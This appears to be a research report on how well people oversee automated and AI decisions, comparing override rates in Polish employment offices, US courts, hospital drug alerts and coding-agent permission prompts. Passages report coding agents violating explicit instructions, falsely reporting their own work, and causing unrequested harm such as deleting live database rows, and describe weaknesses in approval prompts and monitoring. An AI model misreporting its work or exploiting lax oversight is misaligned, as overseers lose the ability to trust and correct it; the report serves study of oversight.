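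Better displays have had mixed results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that set out a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People found errors faster and became more confident, but their accuracy did not change meaningfully. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents at work. They ran tests and inspected outputs but often did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, while their success in finding defects varied widely. Many of them would have looked like careful reviewers in a log of clicks, tests and reading times.

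Fewer reviews should also help if fatigue is the problem. In the test with planted commands that Anthropic commissioned, people blocked fewer dangerous commands later in a session, which suggests fatigue. Time pressure is a related danger. Shaw and Nave's 30-second limit cut accuracy from 51.9% to 38.9% among people with access to the chatbot. But people given more time per case may not use it. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists took 13 seconds per exam with AI support and 21 seconds without it. The support made them less likely to find cancers but also less likely to raise false alarms, in a set of scans with far more cancers than normal screening has.

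### From one session to months of work

All of these remedies were tested in short sessions, often with artificial tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes much of the research on human oversight for this reason. A physician who diagnoses six written cases in 75 minutes has no other patients waiting, and a participant who approves a wrong answer doesn't have to explain it to a customer the next day.

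The AI's error rate in these experiments also differs from that in normal work. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half of the time, and Dratsch and colleagues' system was wrong in 30% of its test cases. These rates let researchers collect enough data in an hour, but a reviewer whose AI errs once in 500 decisions may go weeks without seeing a mistake, and so could become less watchful than anyone in these experiments. Skitka's aid was right far more often, which is closer to normal work, but its users still met a failure about every six minutes.

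The rate at which people catch one kind of error also does not carry over to other kinds. Shaw and Nave used wrong answers that most people find tempting, while Marcoccia and colleagues used film details that participants could hardly check. An AI purchasing agent might make cruder mistakes that a manager would spot at once, or subtler ones that no experiment has tested.

Months of practice could make a reviewer better or worse at catching an AI's errors. Reviewers who find out about the AI's failures may learn where it tends to fail and catch more of them. But Mitchell and colleagues argue that extended use of AI wears down the skills that oversight needs. Sánchez found only one study that measured doctors' unaided performance after they had used AI routinely. Budzyń and colleagues looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI. The doctors found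 adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study had no comparison group, so a change in patients or the season could explain the drop. It also measured how well doctors work alone, not how well they catch an AI's errors.

New reviewers may never develop the skill to catch errors, which may be a bigger problem than losing it. The very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment were best at resisting bad suggestions, and they had presumably gained that experience by reading scans themselves. In an organization where AI has always done the work, nobody gets that practice. Its override rate could fall as experienced reviewers retire, even if the remaining reviewers stay as careful as when they started.

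## Override logs from welfare offices, courts and hospitals

Employment counsellors, judges and doctors have used automated recommendations on real cases for years, and researchers have counted how often they override them. The rates range from under 1% to more than 95%. Most of the systems are simple scoring rules rather than modern AI, but their users have much the same choice as a reviewer in an AI-staffed organization.

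### Polish employment offices

From May 2014 to June 2019, Polish employment offices used software to sort unemployed people into three "assistance profiles" by how employable it rated them. People in the third profile, rated least employable, lost access to nearly all training, apprenticeships and subsidized jobs. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska estimate in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* that this may have affected 300,000 to 400,000 people a year.

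The software assigned each person a profile by adding up points. A counsellor interviewed the person and filled in a questionnaire of 24 questions, eight of which the software answered from existing records. Each answer was worth between 0 and 8 points, and a higher total meant lower employability. More than 22 points put a person in the second profile, and more than 59 in the third.

Counsellors could change the software's result. According to ministry figures cited in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska), 49.3% of counsellors had done so at least once, but they did so in only 0.58% of cases. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) describes the software's role as advising caseworkers, but in practice its advice was nearly always the final decision.

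Counsellors could accept the profile with no extra work, but to change it they had to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect. The software also displayed a reminder that "all the changes of profiles are registered in the system". Counsellors had little time. In 2014 each was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people. The average interview that December took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to fill in, and in 2015 most interviews took four minutes or less. Research for the Panoptykon Foundation, an activist group that later won a court case forcing the ministry to disclose the algorithm, found one short-staffed office that profiled 60 to 70 people a day at about seven minutes each. That adds up to seven or eight hours of interviews a day, which left no time to write justifications.

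Counsellors may also have had little reason to change a profile. In 2011, before the reform, fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people received a place on any employment program. If places remained that scarce, moving a client out of the third profile often only gave them the right to apply for a place they would not get.

The low override rate does not mean that staff agreed with the software. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) reports that counsellors criticized the algorithm but were reluctant to override it. *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* (Flaszyńska, 2020) reports a 2016 ministry survey of 327 employment offices, in which 44.6% said profiling did not help them direct assistance better and 87.8% said the profiles offered the wrong kinds of help. But the second complaint is about the help each profile allowed, not about who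 was placed in it. A counsellor could agree that a client was hard to employ and still think the client should get training.

Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that in most of the offices it inspected, unemployed people had trouble understanding some of the profiling questions, and the suggested answers were open to interpretation, which could have led to wrong profiles. Neither the audit office nor the survey measured how often this produced a wrong profile. If 5% of the profiles were wrong, the recorded changes could have corrected at most 12% of the errors.

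But counsellors had other ways to influence the result. The questionnaire listed 22 possible obstacles to taking up work, but homelessness was not among them. Some counsellors ticked "too much competition" or "health restrictions" for homeless clients, while others made sure these clients ended up in the third profile whatever their score. Counsellors also had to interpret conditional answers, such as a willingness to move abroad if the pay was high enough.

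A single answer could decide someone's profile. One question asked whether people expected to find work on their own, and the answer "no chance, the office should find me a job" scored 7 points. Someone with 55 points from the other questions would be placed in the third profile if the counsellor ticked that answer, but in the second if the counsellor ticked that they had a chance with some support. In both cases, the log would show a profile that nobody had overridden.

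Counsellors could also give clients different help from what the software advised without changing their profiles. In exceptional cases, the law let offices give people in the first profile some of the help reserved for the second. Offices earned bonuses when their clients found work, and one manager, who described having to "pick raisins", told staff to use the exception for the most promising clients.

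So the 0.58% understates counsellors' influence, though it's impossible to tell by how much or whether their workarounds made the profiles more accurate. Similar workarounds could develop in an AI-staffed organization. A manager who has to justify each refusal in writing may instead change what they tell the AI, for example by entering a smaller floor area so that it orders fewer chairs. The override rate then falls, but the AI has false information about the building, which may affect its other decisions.

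People in the third profile kept free health insurance without having to look for work. According to Flaszyńska, the questionnaire eventually circulated online, and some clients also manipulated the software by giving the answers that would put them in that profile. Under the ministry's manual, counsellors could change a profile when a client's answers did not match their attitude. Few changes were recorded, so counsellors either seldom noticed such cases or seldom acted on them openly.

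In *Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r* (Trybunał Konstytucyjny, 2018), Poland's Constitutional Tribunal struck down the provision that let a minister decide by regulation how profiling would work, but accepted that people had no separate right to appeal against their profile. The ruling led to the end of profiling, which parliament abolished the following year. The tribunal objected to how the government had made the rules, so its ruling doesn't show whether the profiles were accurate.

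### Bail and sentencing in American courts

American judges have more independence than Polish counsellors and depart from automated advice more freely. Kentucky has used scores since 1976 to help judges decide on bail, the conditions under which a defendant can go free before trial. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*, the version used from March 2011 to July 2013 ran from 0 to 24 points, and 14 or more counted as high risk.

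Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied what happened when Kentucky began to recommend lenient bail for lower-risk defendants. Judges could already see the risk scores, so the recommendations added no information about risk. Lenient decisions still rose by 30–40% in marginal cases, which suggests that judges did not use the system only for information.

Albright attributes this to who gets blamed for mistakes. When a judge releases someone who is then arrested again, the mistake is visible, and the judge is more exposed to blame if the release went against a recommendation. Judges can use a recommendation to defend a decision that some of them may have wanted to make anyway.

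Override rates can also fall in this way. Suppose judges would grant lenient bail in 50% of marginal cases if they saw only the score. A 30–40% increase would raise this to 65–70%, so the share of decisions that go against the lenient advice would fall from 50% to 30–35%. The scores would be no more accurate, and the judges may be reading the files as carefully as before. An AI-staffed organization could see a similar fall after telling its managers that nobody will blame them for following the AI.

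The example also shows that agreement is a poor measure of the system's influence. Judges follow the advice in up to 70% of cases, but in 50% they would have made the same decision without it. Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's recommendation also makes it possible to measure this difference.

Albright also found that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. The cases may have differed in ways that the judges knew about but the score left out. Even so, the finding is a reason not to assume that overrides are corrections, because human review can add bias that an overall override rate doesn't show.

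In Virginia, judges used risk scores when sentencing people for felonies. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that the scores changed sentences, but that judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways. There was no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration. In an earlier version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) reported that judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high risk of reoffending, and seemed to use the scores less over time.

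Judges have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they see young people as less to blame. This leniency is a mistake if the only aim is to prevent future crime, so the AI error rate, e, depends on what the decision is supposed to achieve. Even a score that predicts reoffending perfectly can lead to a sentence that the judge has good reason to reject.

Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, makes a similar point about caseworkers who can depart from an algorithm when assigning unemployed people to programs. The algorithm favors people with a high predicted risk of staying unemployed, but they may not be the people a program would help most. Even perfect predictions could therefore send people to the wrong programs, which gives caseworkers room to improve on the algorithm. In a company, an AI purchasing agent might correctly identify the cheapest supplier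 while the manager cares more about keeping a second supplier in business. If the manager stops overriding the agent, they may have given up on keeping that supplier.

Judges also varied widely in how they responded to the scores, according to Stevenson and Doleac's (2018) brief on Kentucky and Virginia. The overall rate can therefore change when cases are divided differently among them. Suppose one judge departs from 10% of recommendations and another from 70%. The overall rate is 40% if they share the cases equally, but 25% if the first judge takes three-quarters of them. A company that sends more approval requests to its most agreeable manager will see its override rate fall in the same way.

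*Ghosting the Machine* (2023) found that judges in Pennsylvania overwhelmingly ignored the recommendations of a sentencing tool introduced in 2020, and argues that personal distrust of such tools can't explain this. An override log could easily fail to show this behavior. Suppose a tool recommends the standard sentence in 90% of cases, and a judge who never reads its reports also gives that sentence in 90% of cases. If the two are unrelated, they will match 82% of the time by chance, and the log will show an override rate of only 18%.

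### Drug alerts in hospitals

When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, the software may warn that the dose is too high, that the patient is allergic or that the drug interacts badly with another. The doctor can change the order or override the alert and prescribe the drug anyway. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. Experts in these studies also judged whether the overrides were appropriate. The table shows the range across studies for five types of alert.

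| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Risks for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |
| Kidney problems | 74–97% | 27–88% |

A high override rate is as ambiguous as a low one. Suppose doctors at two hospitals override 90% of drug-interaction alerts. If 95% of the overrides at the first hospital are appropriate, its doctors wrongly dismiss 4.5% of all alerts. If only 30% are appropriate at the second, its doctors wrongly dismiss 63%. The first hospital should probably remove most of its alerts, while the second needs its doctors to take them more seriously.

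The experts who graded the same overrides usually agreed, which makes their judgments more trustworthy. But they could still be wrong, since two pharmacists who apply the same guideline can both repeat its mistakes.

A doctor who is logged as overriding an alert may still follow some of its advice. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) examined 7,098 interaction alerts from a Saudi hospital in 2020. Doctors overrode 92.2% of them. The most common reasons they gave were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). So in about 60% of the overrides, doctors said they were taking at least part of the advice. If they all did what they said, they fully dismissed only about 37% of the alerts. But entering a reason is easy and doesn't prove that anyone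 later monitored the patient.

*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* makes the same point about another hospital system. A doctor may override an alert but later act on it by stopping one of the drugs or ordering a heart test, and the log still records an override. Despite the system's high override rate, 88.4% of survey respondents rated it moderately to very useful.

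A few repetitive alerts can also largely determine the override rate. The same paper describes a study by Edrees and colleagues in which doctors overrode 87.3% of the most serious interaction alerts. More than half of those alerts were about taking ondansetron, a nausea drug, with other drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm. Doctors overrode 96.5% of the ondansetron alerts. If the hospital had switched these alerts off, the override rate would have dropped to about 78% or lower, even if doctors had behaved the same way.

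### Why the rates differ

Much research on human oversight traces overreliance to how people think. *How Context Matters*, which draws on the Polish case, argues that policy, organization, professionalism and technology also affect how well frontline staff can oversee an automated system. The three settings support this, because people with little time overrode almost nothing in Poland but dismiss most alerts in hospitals.

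The difference may come partly from effort, as in the experiment where people corrected fewer AI-suggested labels when correcting them took more work. In Poland, accepting the profile was easier, whereas in a hospital, dismissing an alert may take a few seconds and accepting it can mean finding another drug. Time pressure would then push the override rate down in Poland and up in hospitals. Accuracy probably matters too, since many drug alerts are irrelevant to the patient. In primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, which had removed many unimportant alerts, doctors accepted 40% of the rest, according to *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*.

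Some employers also limit how many overrides their staff may make. An owner who sees overrides fall should therefore check whether the approval screen or the override rules changed that month before concluding that the AI has improved.

Fear of blame also affects how often people override. In Poland the ministry could see who had changed a profile, but a counsellor who left a wrong one unchanged did not stand out. Kentucky's recommendations gave judges who followed them similar protection from blame. Doctors are a partial exception. They override most alerts, even though they remain responsible for their patients whatever the software advises and a dismissed warning would look bad if the patient came to harm. Fear of blame may have less effect when warnings are constant and harm is rare.

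People in all three settings get poor feedback on their decisions. Some of the unemployed people Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska interviewed did not know that the office was profiling them, so they could hardly complain about the result. A judge may hear that a released defendant has been arrested again, but can't find out whether a defendant held in jail would have stayed out of trouble. Judges therefore learn mainly about the times they were too lenient. A doctor may dismiss many valid warnings before a patient is visibly harmed, and each time nothing happens, the next warning seems less important.

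### What the accepted decisions hide

Expert grading of overrides provides much more information than a simple log, but it leaves the accepted recommendations unexamined. Software at the Harvard-affiliated practices produced 24,849 interaction alerts between 2009 and 2011, and doctors overrode 60% of them. Experts graded 496 of the overrides and judged 68.2% appropriate. Many of the other 158 left patients at higher risk of serious harm, such as a sharp fall in blood pressure or damage to the heart.

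If the graded overrides were typical, doctors rightly dismissed about 41% of all alerts and wrongly dismissed about 19%. They accepted the other 40%, which nobody graded. The table shows what these figures would mean in the two extreme cases, using the terms from the start of this report for a wrong alert and a reviewer who dismisses it.

| | All accepted alerts were right | All accepted alerts were wrong |
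|---|---|---|
| Share of alerts that were wrong (e) | 41% | 81% |
| Hit rate (h) | 100% | 51% |
| False override rate (f) | 32% | 100% |

In the first case, doctors caught every bad alert and dismissed about a third of the good ones. In the second, they caught only half of the bad alerts and dismissed every good one, which is worse than choosing at random. The first case is probably closer to the truth, but the graded overrides can't establish that. Those overrides may also have been atypical, because the researchers took eight from each of the 62 doctors and other providers with the highest override rates.

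The uncertainty is much greater when people accept nearly everything. In Poland, experts could have graded every changed profile and still known nothing about the 99.42% left unchanged. An organization whose managers override 2% of an AI's decisions has the same problem, so it should spend most of its checking effort on a random sample of the decisions they accepted. When the outcome of a decision later becomes known, the organization can also compare it with the reviewer's choice, as researchers have done in child-welfare screening and hiring.

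## Usage data from coding agents

Coding agents produce far more override data than welfare offices or hospitals, because they can ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day and record every answer. In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%. The refusal rate apparently fell from 7% to 3% in about five months.

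Anthropic did not specify which users or dates either figure covers. The two rates may therefore describe different people answering different prompts, which may explain part of the fall.

### What the prompts ask and what the log records

In manual mode, Claude Code can read files freely but stops for approval before editing a file or running most commands. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the agent is about to run a project's tests. The prompt shows a short description, the exact command and four options: yes; yes, and don't ask again about this kind of command; yes, and switch to automatic checking; and no. Only the last is a veto. The second and third approve the command and also remove later prompts from the count.

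An approval prompt shows the command but not its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, gives the example of a routine-looking request to run a setup script. A user who approves it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. Uninformative prompts like this contributed to the damage in 31 of the reports. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), no earlier study had examined how developers understand and decide on individual requests from coding agents, so researchers know much more about how often people approve than about why.

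Organizations can export their own records of this activity, as Anthropic's *Monitoring usage* explains. For Cowork, a related product, Anthropic says the log records the tool the agent requested, whether the answer was "accept" or "reject", and whether it came from a person or a setting for each decision.

Counting automatic acceptances can lower the override rate a lot. Suppose people answer 100 prompts and refuse 7, while their settings automatically accept another 133 commands. They refused 7% of the prompts, but only 3% of all logged decisions were refusals. Anthropic describes both of its figures as rates for prompts, so it probably left automatic acceptances out, but a manager who calculates a rate from an exported log could easily include them.

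### Fewer mistakes or less checking

The best evidence that Claude Code simply makes fewer mistakes comes from Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that between August and December 2025, the average number of times staff stepped in during a session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This looks like Organization A in the opening example, where people override less because there is less to correct.

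However, Claude itself judged which sessions had succeeded. If nobody complains during a session, a model reading the record may count it as a success even if the code fails a week later. The two trends are therefore not fully independent. They also end before the fall from 7% to 3% began, although Anthropic released new models in between, and at least one of them very likely made fewer mistakes.

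Outside researchers have found a similar decline. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 20,574 real sessions for points where a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. The number of these breakdowns per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. But breakdowns were more than twice as common in code-editor sessions as in command-line sessions, which made up a larger share of the later data. That shift could have caused part of the decline.

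A bigger problem with using these logs to explain a falling override rate is that Tang and colleagues could count a mistake only if the developer noticed it and said so. If developers had stopped checking, the logs would also show fewer breakdowns.

The kinds of breakdown also changed, with violations of the developer's explicit instructions and the agent's false reports about its own work making up a growing share. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code and claims of completion because honesty and obedience to instructions are harder to measure. If so, the AI is adapting to what its trainers measure, much as it might adapt to a reviewer. False reports are a particular problem for reviewers, who often depend on the agent's account of its work.

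Anthropic interprets its 97% approval rate differently. It thinks a rate that high suggests that many users approve prompts without reading them, although it accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. The rate alone can't show whether users read the prompts. The test with planted commands and developers' accounts of their own behavior are more direct evidence of careless approval.

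Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. They asked how often the developers approved seven kinds of agent action without close review, from reading secret files to changing live systems, and 64% said they often did so for at least one kind. Among developers who carefully read most or all of the code their agents wrote, the figure was still 61%. An organization could therefore have excellent code review while its staff approve agents' actions without close review.

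Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. But the survey relied on volunteers describing their own habits. It also took place only once, so it can help explain why refusals are rare but not why they became rarer.

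Users still reject 39% of plans, and Anthropic takes this to mean that they examine plans more closely than single commands. That may be right, but because a plan combines many choices, plans could be rejected more often even if users paid equal attention to both. If a plan contains 16 separate choices, a user has a 3% chance of objecting to each, and one objection is enough to reject the plan, the user will reject about 39% of plans.

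### Prompts that users switched off

Many users now skip some or all permission prompts. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that allowed some commands without asking, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission prompts entirely.

Removing routine prompts should by itself raise the refusal rate on those that remain. Suppose users refuse 70 of 1,000 prompts, or 7%. If they then write rules that skip the prompts for 500 commands they always approve, the same 70 refusals come from the remaining 500 prompts, and the rate doubles to 14%. For the rate to fall to 3%, refusals would have to drop from 70 to 15. If such rules spread between March and August, something else must have pushed the rate down by more than the published figures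 suggest, unless Anthropic counted differently the second time.

The rules also let errors bypass review. Most of them are very broad: 43% of users had a rule that allowed any command to a program such as Python, which can do almost anything on a computer, and another 5% allowed every command. A user who writes such a rule has in effect approved thousands of future commands without seeing them. In the study of damaged files, 80 of the 290 reports involved actions that an agent took with automatic approval. (Those reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they don't show how often automatic approval leads to damage.)

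People who see fewer prompts don't necessarily examine the remaining ones more closely. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants wrote their own permission rules and others only answered prompts as usual. The group with rules approved 67% of prompts for actions that went beyond the task, compared with 40% in the other group. Because the rules had already settled some of the actions, the two groups saw different mixes of prompts, so the comparison doesn't prove that writing rules made anyone careless. But in the randomized part of the study, the group with rules also blocked less overreach in total, by 25 percentage points, though that group had only 16 people.

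### From approving to monitoring

People who switch off approval prompts can still watch the agent and interrupt it. Anthropic's February study found that users with fewer than 50 sessions approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but do so by monitoring its work and stepping in when needed rather than approving each action.

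This would explain a falling veto rate without any loss of control. A user who once clicked "no" now stops the agent halfway through, and the objection appears in a different log. Whether people step in more or less often overall depends on how many prompts they used to see. Suppose a new user interrupts 5% of turns and, independently, refuses 3% of prompts. With one prompt per turn, they step in during about 8% of turns, and with five prompts, about 18%. An experienced user who approves everything automatically and interrupts 9% of turns steps in slightly more often than the new user who sees one prompt per turn, but about half as often as the one who sees five.

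The experienced users also used the tool unusually often, and they may have worked differently from the start. The comparison of automatic approval covers only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. Anthropic adds that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

Independent logs show no such rise over time. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to make their logs public. Claude Code users interrupted about 4.5% of turns, and this rate stayed stable over the months of the study, even though the share of sessions in which agents wrote nearly all the code more than doubled. Softer objections, where a user waits for the agent to finish and then tells it to change something, followed about 46% of prompts.

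| What the count covers | Share refused, interrupted or corrected | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts, March 2026 | 7% | Anthropic |
| Permission prompts, August 2026 | 3% | Anthropic |
| Plans | 39% | Anthropic |
| Turns interrupted, new users | 5% | Anthropic |
| Turns interrupted, experienced users | about 9% | Anthropic |
| Turns interrupted, open-source developers | 4.5% | Baumann and colleagues |
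| User prompts that object to the agent's work | about 46% | Baumann and colleagues |

The same product can thus have an override rate of 3% or nearly 50%. Permission prompts record only what users refuse in advance, but users exert most of their influence later, through amendments. The surveillance court's records had the opposite gap, because most of the court's changes came before its formal decision.

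People who object often can still miss the errors that matter. Baumann and colleagues ran an automated security scanner on the code that developers kept. It found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines where agents had written more than 99% of the code, against 0.12 where people had written all of it. Users objected about equally often regardless of how much of the code the agent wrote, and they kept a larger share of the agent's output when it wrote nearly all the code. Baumann and colleagues say this could reflect better code or less scrutiny. The scanner results favor the second explanation, at least for security, though the projects may also have differed in other ways.

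Mitchell and colleagues doubt that monitoring can last as a form of control because, in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As a system takes over more of the work, its operators get less practice and lose track of what it is doing, so they are less able to step in when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues think AI agents make this worse, because the agents act faster than people can follow and users must monitor them while doing their own work.

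The position paper considers the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. It responds that a search engine returns results for someone to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that someone must authorize while a longer plan unfolds. It also rejects the idea that better explanations would be enough, since tired users may not read them and a fluent explanation can increase misplaced trust. However, it has no new data on how people who supervise agents change over months or years.

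Anthropic's data count against the simplest version of the argument, that supervising an agent steadily wears people down, because experienced users interrupt more often than new ones. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, about 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. Users made another 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because they had already received enough help. Impatience may therefore account for a good deal of a rising interruption rate.

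Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their survey of developers. Of those surveyed, 65% said they intervened when the agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, but only 34% said they did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Experienced users could be getting better at steering agents towards what they want and worse at noticing danger. Both sides would then be partly right, but we couldn't tell that from the total number of interruptions.

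Someone who runs four agents at once can interrupt any of them but will probably miss much of what each one does. Cursor, which makes a competing coding tool, reports that 86.6% of its most engaged users started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of users in a middle band. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, but only 20% logged or audited its actions.

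Anthropic advises governments not to require people to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Mitchell and colleagues also oppose endless prompts, and suggest that people review each logical unit of work after the agent finishes it, take enforced breaks, and regularly practice without AI. They disagree with Anthropic mainly about whether people who have stopped approving actions will remain able to supervise agents.

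### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review and had a model grade how much harm the agent did in each and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant something like deleting rows from a live database. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and in 2.4% of those where an automatic check replaced the person.

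These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic did not publish how often each kind of session gets flagged. Suppose its systems flag 100 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 100,000 automatic ones. Serious harm would occur in about 6 manual sessions and 7 automatic ones per 100,000, so automatic checking would have no advantage. If the systems flag both kinds equally often, serious harm is less common in automatic sessions.

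Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have had different tasks and skills, and the model may have made grading mistakes. Broad permission rules still apply in manual mode but not in automatic mode, so some of the harmful actions in "manually approved" sessions may never have appeared in a prompt. Those actions would be evidence that the rules are dangerous, but little evidence of how well people review what they see. A fairer test would assign users to each mode at random and record whether a person had approved each harmful action.

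Anthropic has a commercial interest in automatic checking because agents that stop less often can do more work. It reports that business customers who adopted the feature complete about 25% more code submissions. That interest doesn't make the figures wrong, and Simon Willison, an independent developer, also thinks that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. Anthropic warned in its March post that automatic checking was no substitute for careful human review of important systems.

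### Data from other makers

Data from other companies could help show whether the fall is particular to Claude Code, but none has published a comparable refusal rate. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and asks for permission only to go outside it. Its users therefore are not asked about many of the routine actions that Claude Code users may have to approve. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found 15 commercial systems that ask for approval while an agent works, but they differ in what triggers a request and what options the user has. Some let the user edit an action before approving it, so a user who might have refused the action can change it instead.

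*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The other 720 would once have interrupted a person, but a second AI agent now reviews them. It approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

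OpenAI also reports that the automatic reviewer approves 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. The reviewer therefore rarely blocks what people would allow, but the sample excludes everything people refused, so it can't be used to calculate a human override rate. Trębacz and colleagues describe habits like those of Claude Code users. Some people approved commands they didn't fully understand, and a sizable minority allowed every command that began with "python".

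Public records of finished code are also hard to interpret. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* reports that projects on the code-sharing site GitHub accepted 91.5% of the code submissions it attributed to Claude Code and 43.3% of those it attributed to Jules, another coding agent. But agents can sometimes accept their own submissions, so a high acceptance rate doesn't mean that a person approved the code.

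The OpenAI breakdown also shows that a human refusal rate may soon cover only a small share of an agent's actions. If the user refuses one of the three actions that still reach them, they override 33% of the requests they see but 0.01% of what the agent did.

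## Audits that compare overrides with AI error rates

Usage logs show how often reviewers reject an AI's proposals, but not how many bad proposals they accept. An organization can find out by having independent auditors decide a random sample of the cases again, including both accepted and overridden proposals. The auditors shouldn't see what the AI proposed or what the reviewer did, because they might go along with a decision they know a colleague has approved. They also need the original evidence, because an auditor who reads only the AI's summary will miss the same factual errors as the reviewer.

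### From a sample to a hit rate

Suppose a company's reviewers looked at 10,000 AI decisions and overrode 200. Auditors decide those 200 cases again and conclude that the reviewers were right to override the AI in 150 of them. The auditors do the same for 200 of the 9,800 accepted cases and find that the AI was wrong in six, or 3%.

If 3% of all accepted decisions are wrong, the reviewers missed about 294 errors. Together with the 150 they caught, that makes 444 errors, so the AI error rate is 4.4% and the hit rate is 150 out of 444, or 34%. The other 50 overrides rejected correct decisions, which gives a false override rate of about 0.5%. The audit therefore estimates all three quantities that the override rate combines.

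But the hit rate is a very rough estimate. With six errors in a sample of 200, the 95% interval for the share of accepted decisions that are wrong runs from about 1.4% to 6.4%. The reviewers may have missed as few as 137 errors and caught 52%, or missed as many as 627 and caught 19%. Each error in the sample represents 49 in the full set, so the estimated hit rate would have been 38% if the auditors had found five errors instead of six, and 30% if they had found seven.

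The table shows how the range narrows in larger audits, if 3% of the sampled decisions are wrong each time.

| Accepted decisions audited | Errors found | Likely share of accepted decisions that are wrong | Likely hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 1.0–8.5% | 15–60% |
| 200 | 6 | 1.4–6.4% | 19–52% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 2.1–4.3% | 26–42% |
| 2,000 | 60 | 2.3–3.8% | 28–40% |

Small audits are especially poor at showing gradual change. Suppose reviewers catch 150 errors every year, but the share of errors they catch falls from 45% to 30% because the AI makes more mistakes. Auditors who check 200 accepted decisions a year would expect to find about four errors in the first year and seven in the second, a difference that chance could easily produce.

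But a small audit can detect a collapse. Two of the organizations in the opening example had override rates of 2%, one because its AI had improved and the other because its reviewers had stopped checking. If auditors sampled 200 accepted decisions at each, they would find about one error at the first and 17 at the second. At the third organization, where most errors bypassed review, they would find about 37 errors in a sample of 200 decisions that no person had seen.

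Auditing 1,000 decisions at half an hour each takes 500 hours, so most organizations will probably combine a small audit with quicker checks, such as planting known errors in the reviewers' queue.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Waiting to see how each decision turns out would cost even less, but an organization often sees the outcome only for the option it chose. If a manager vetoes the AI's choice of supplier, for example, nobody finds out how that supplier would have performed. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), where the main example is bail judges, who never learn how the people they detain would have behaved if released.

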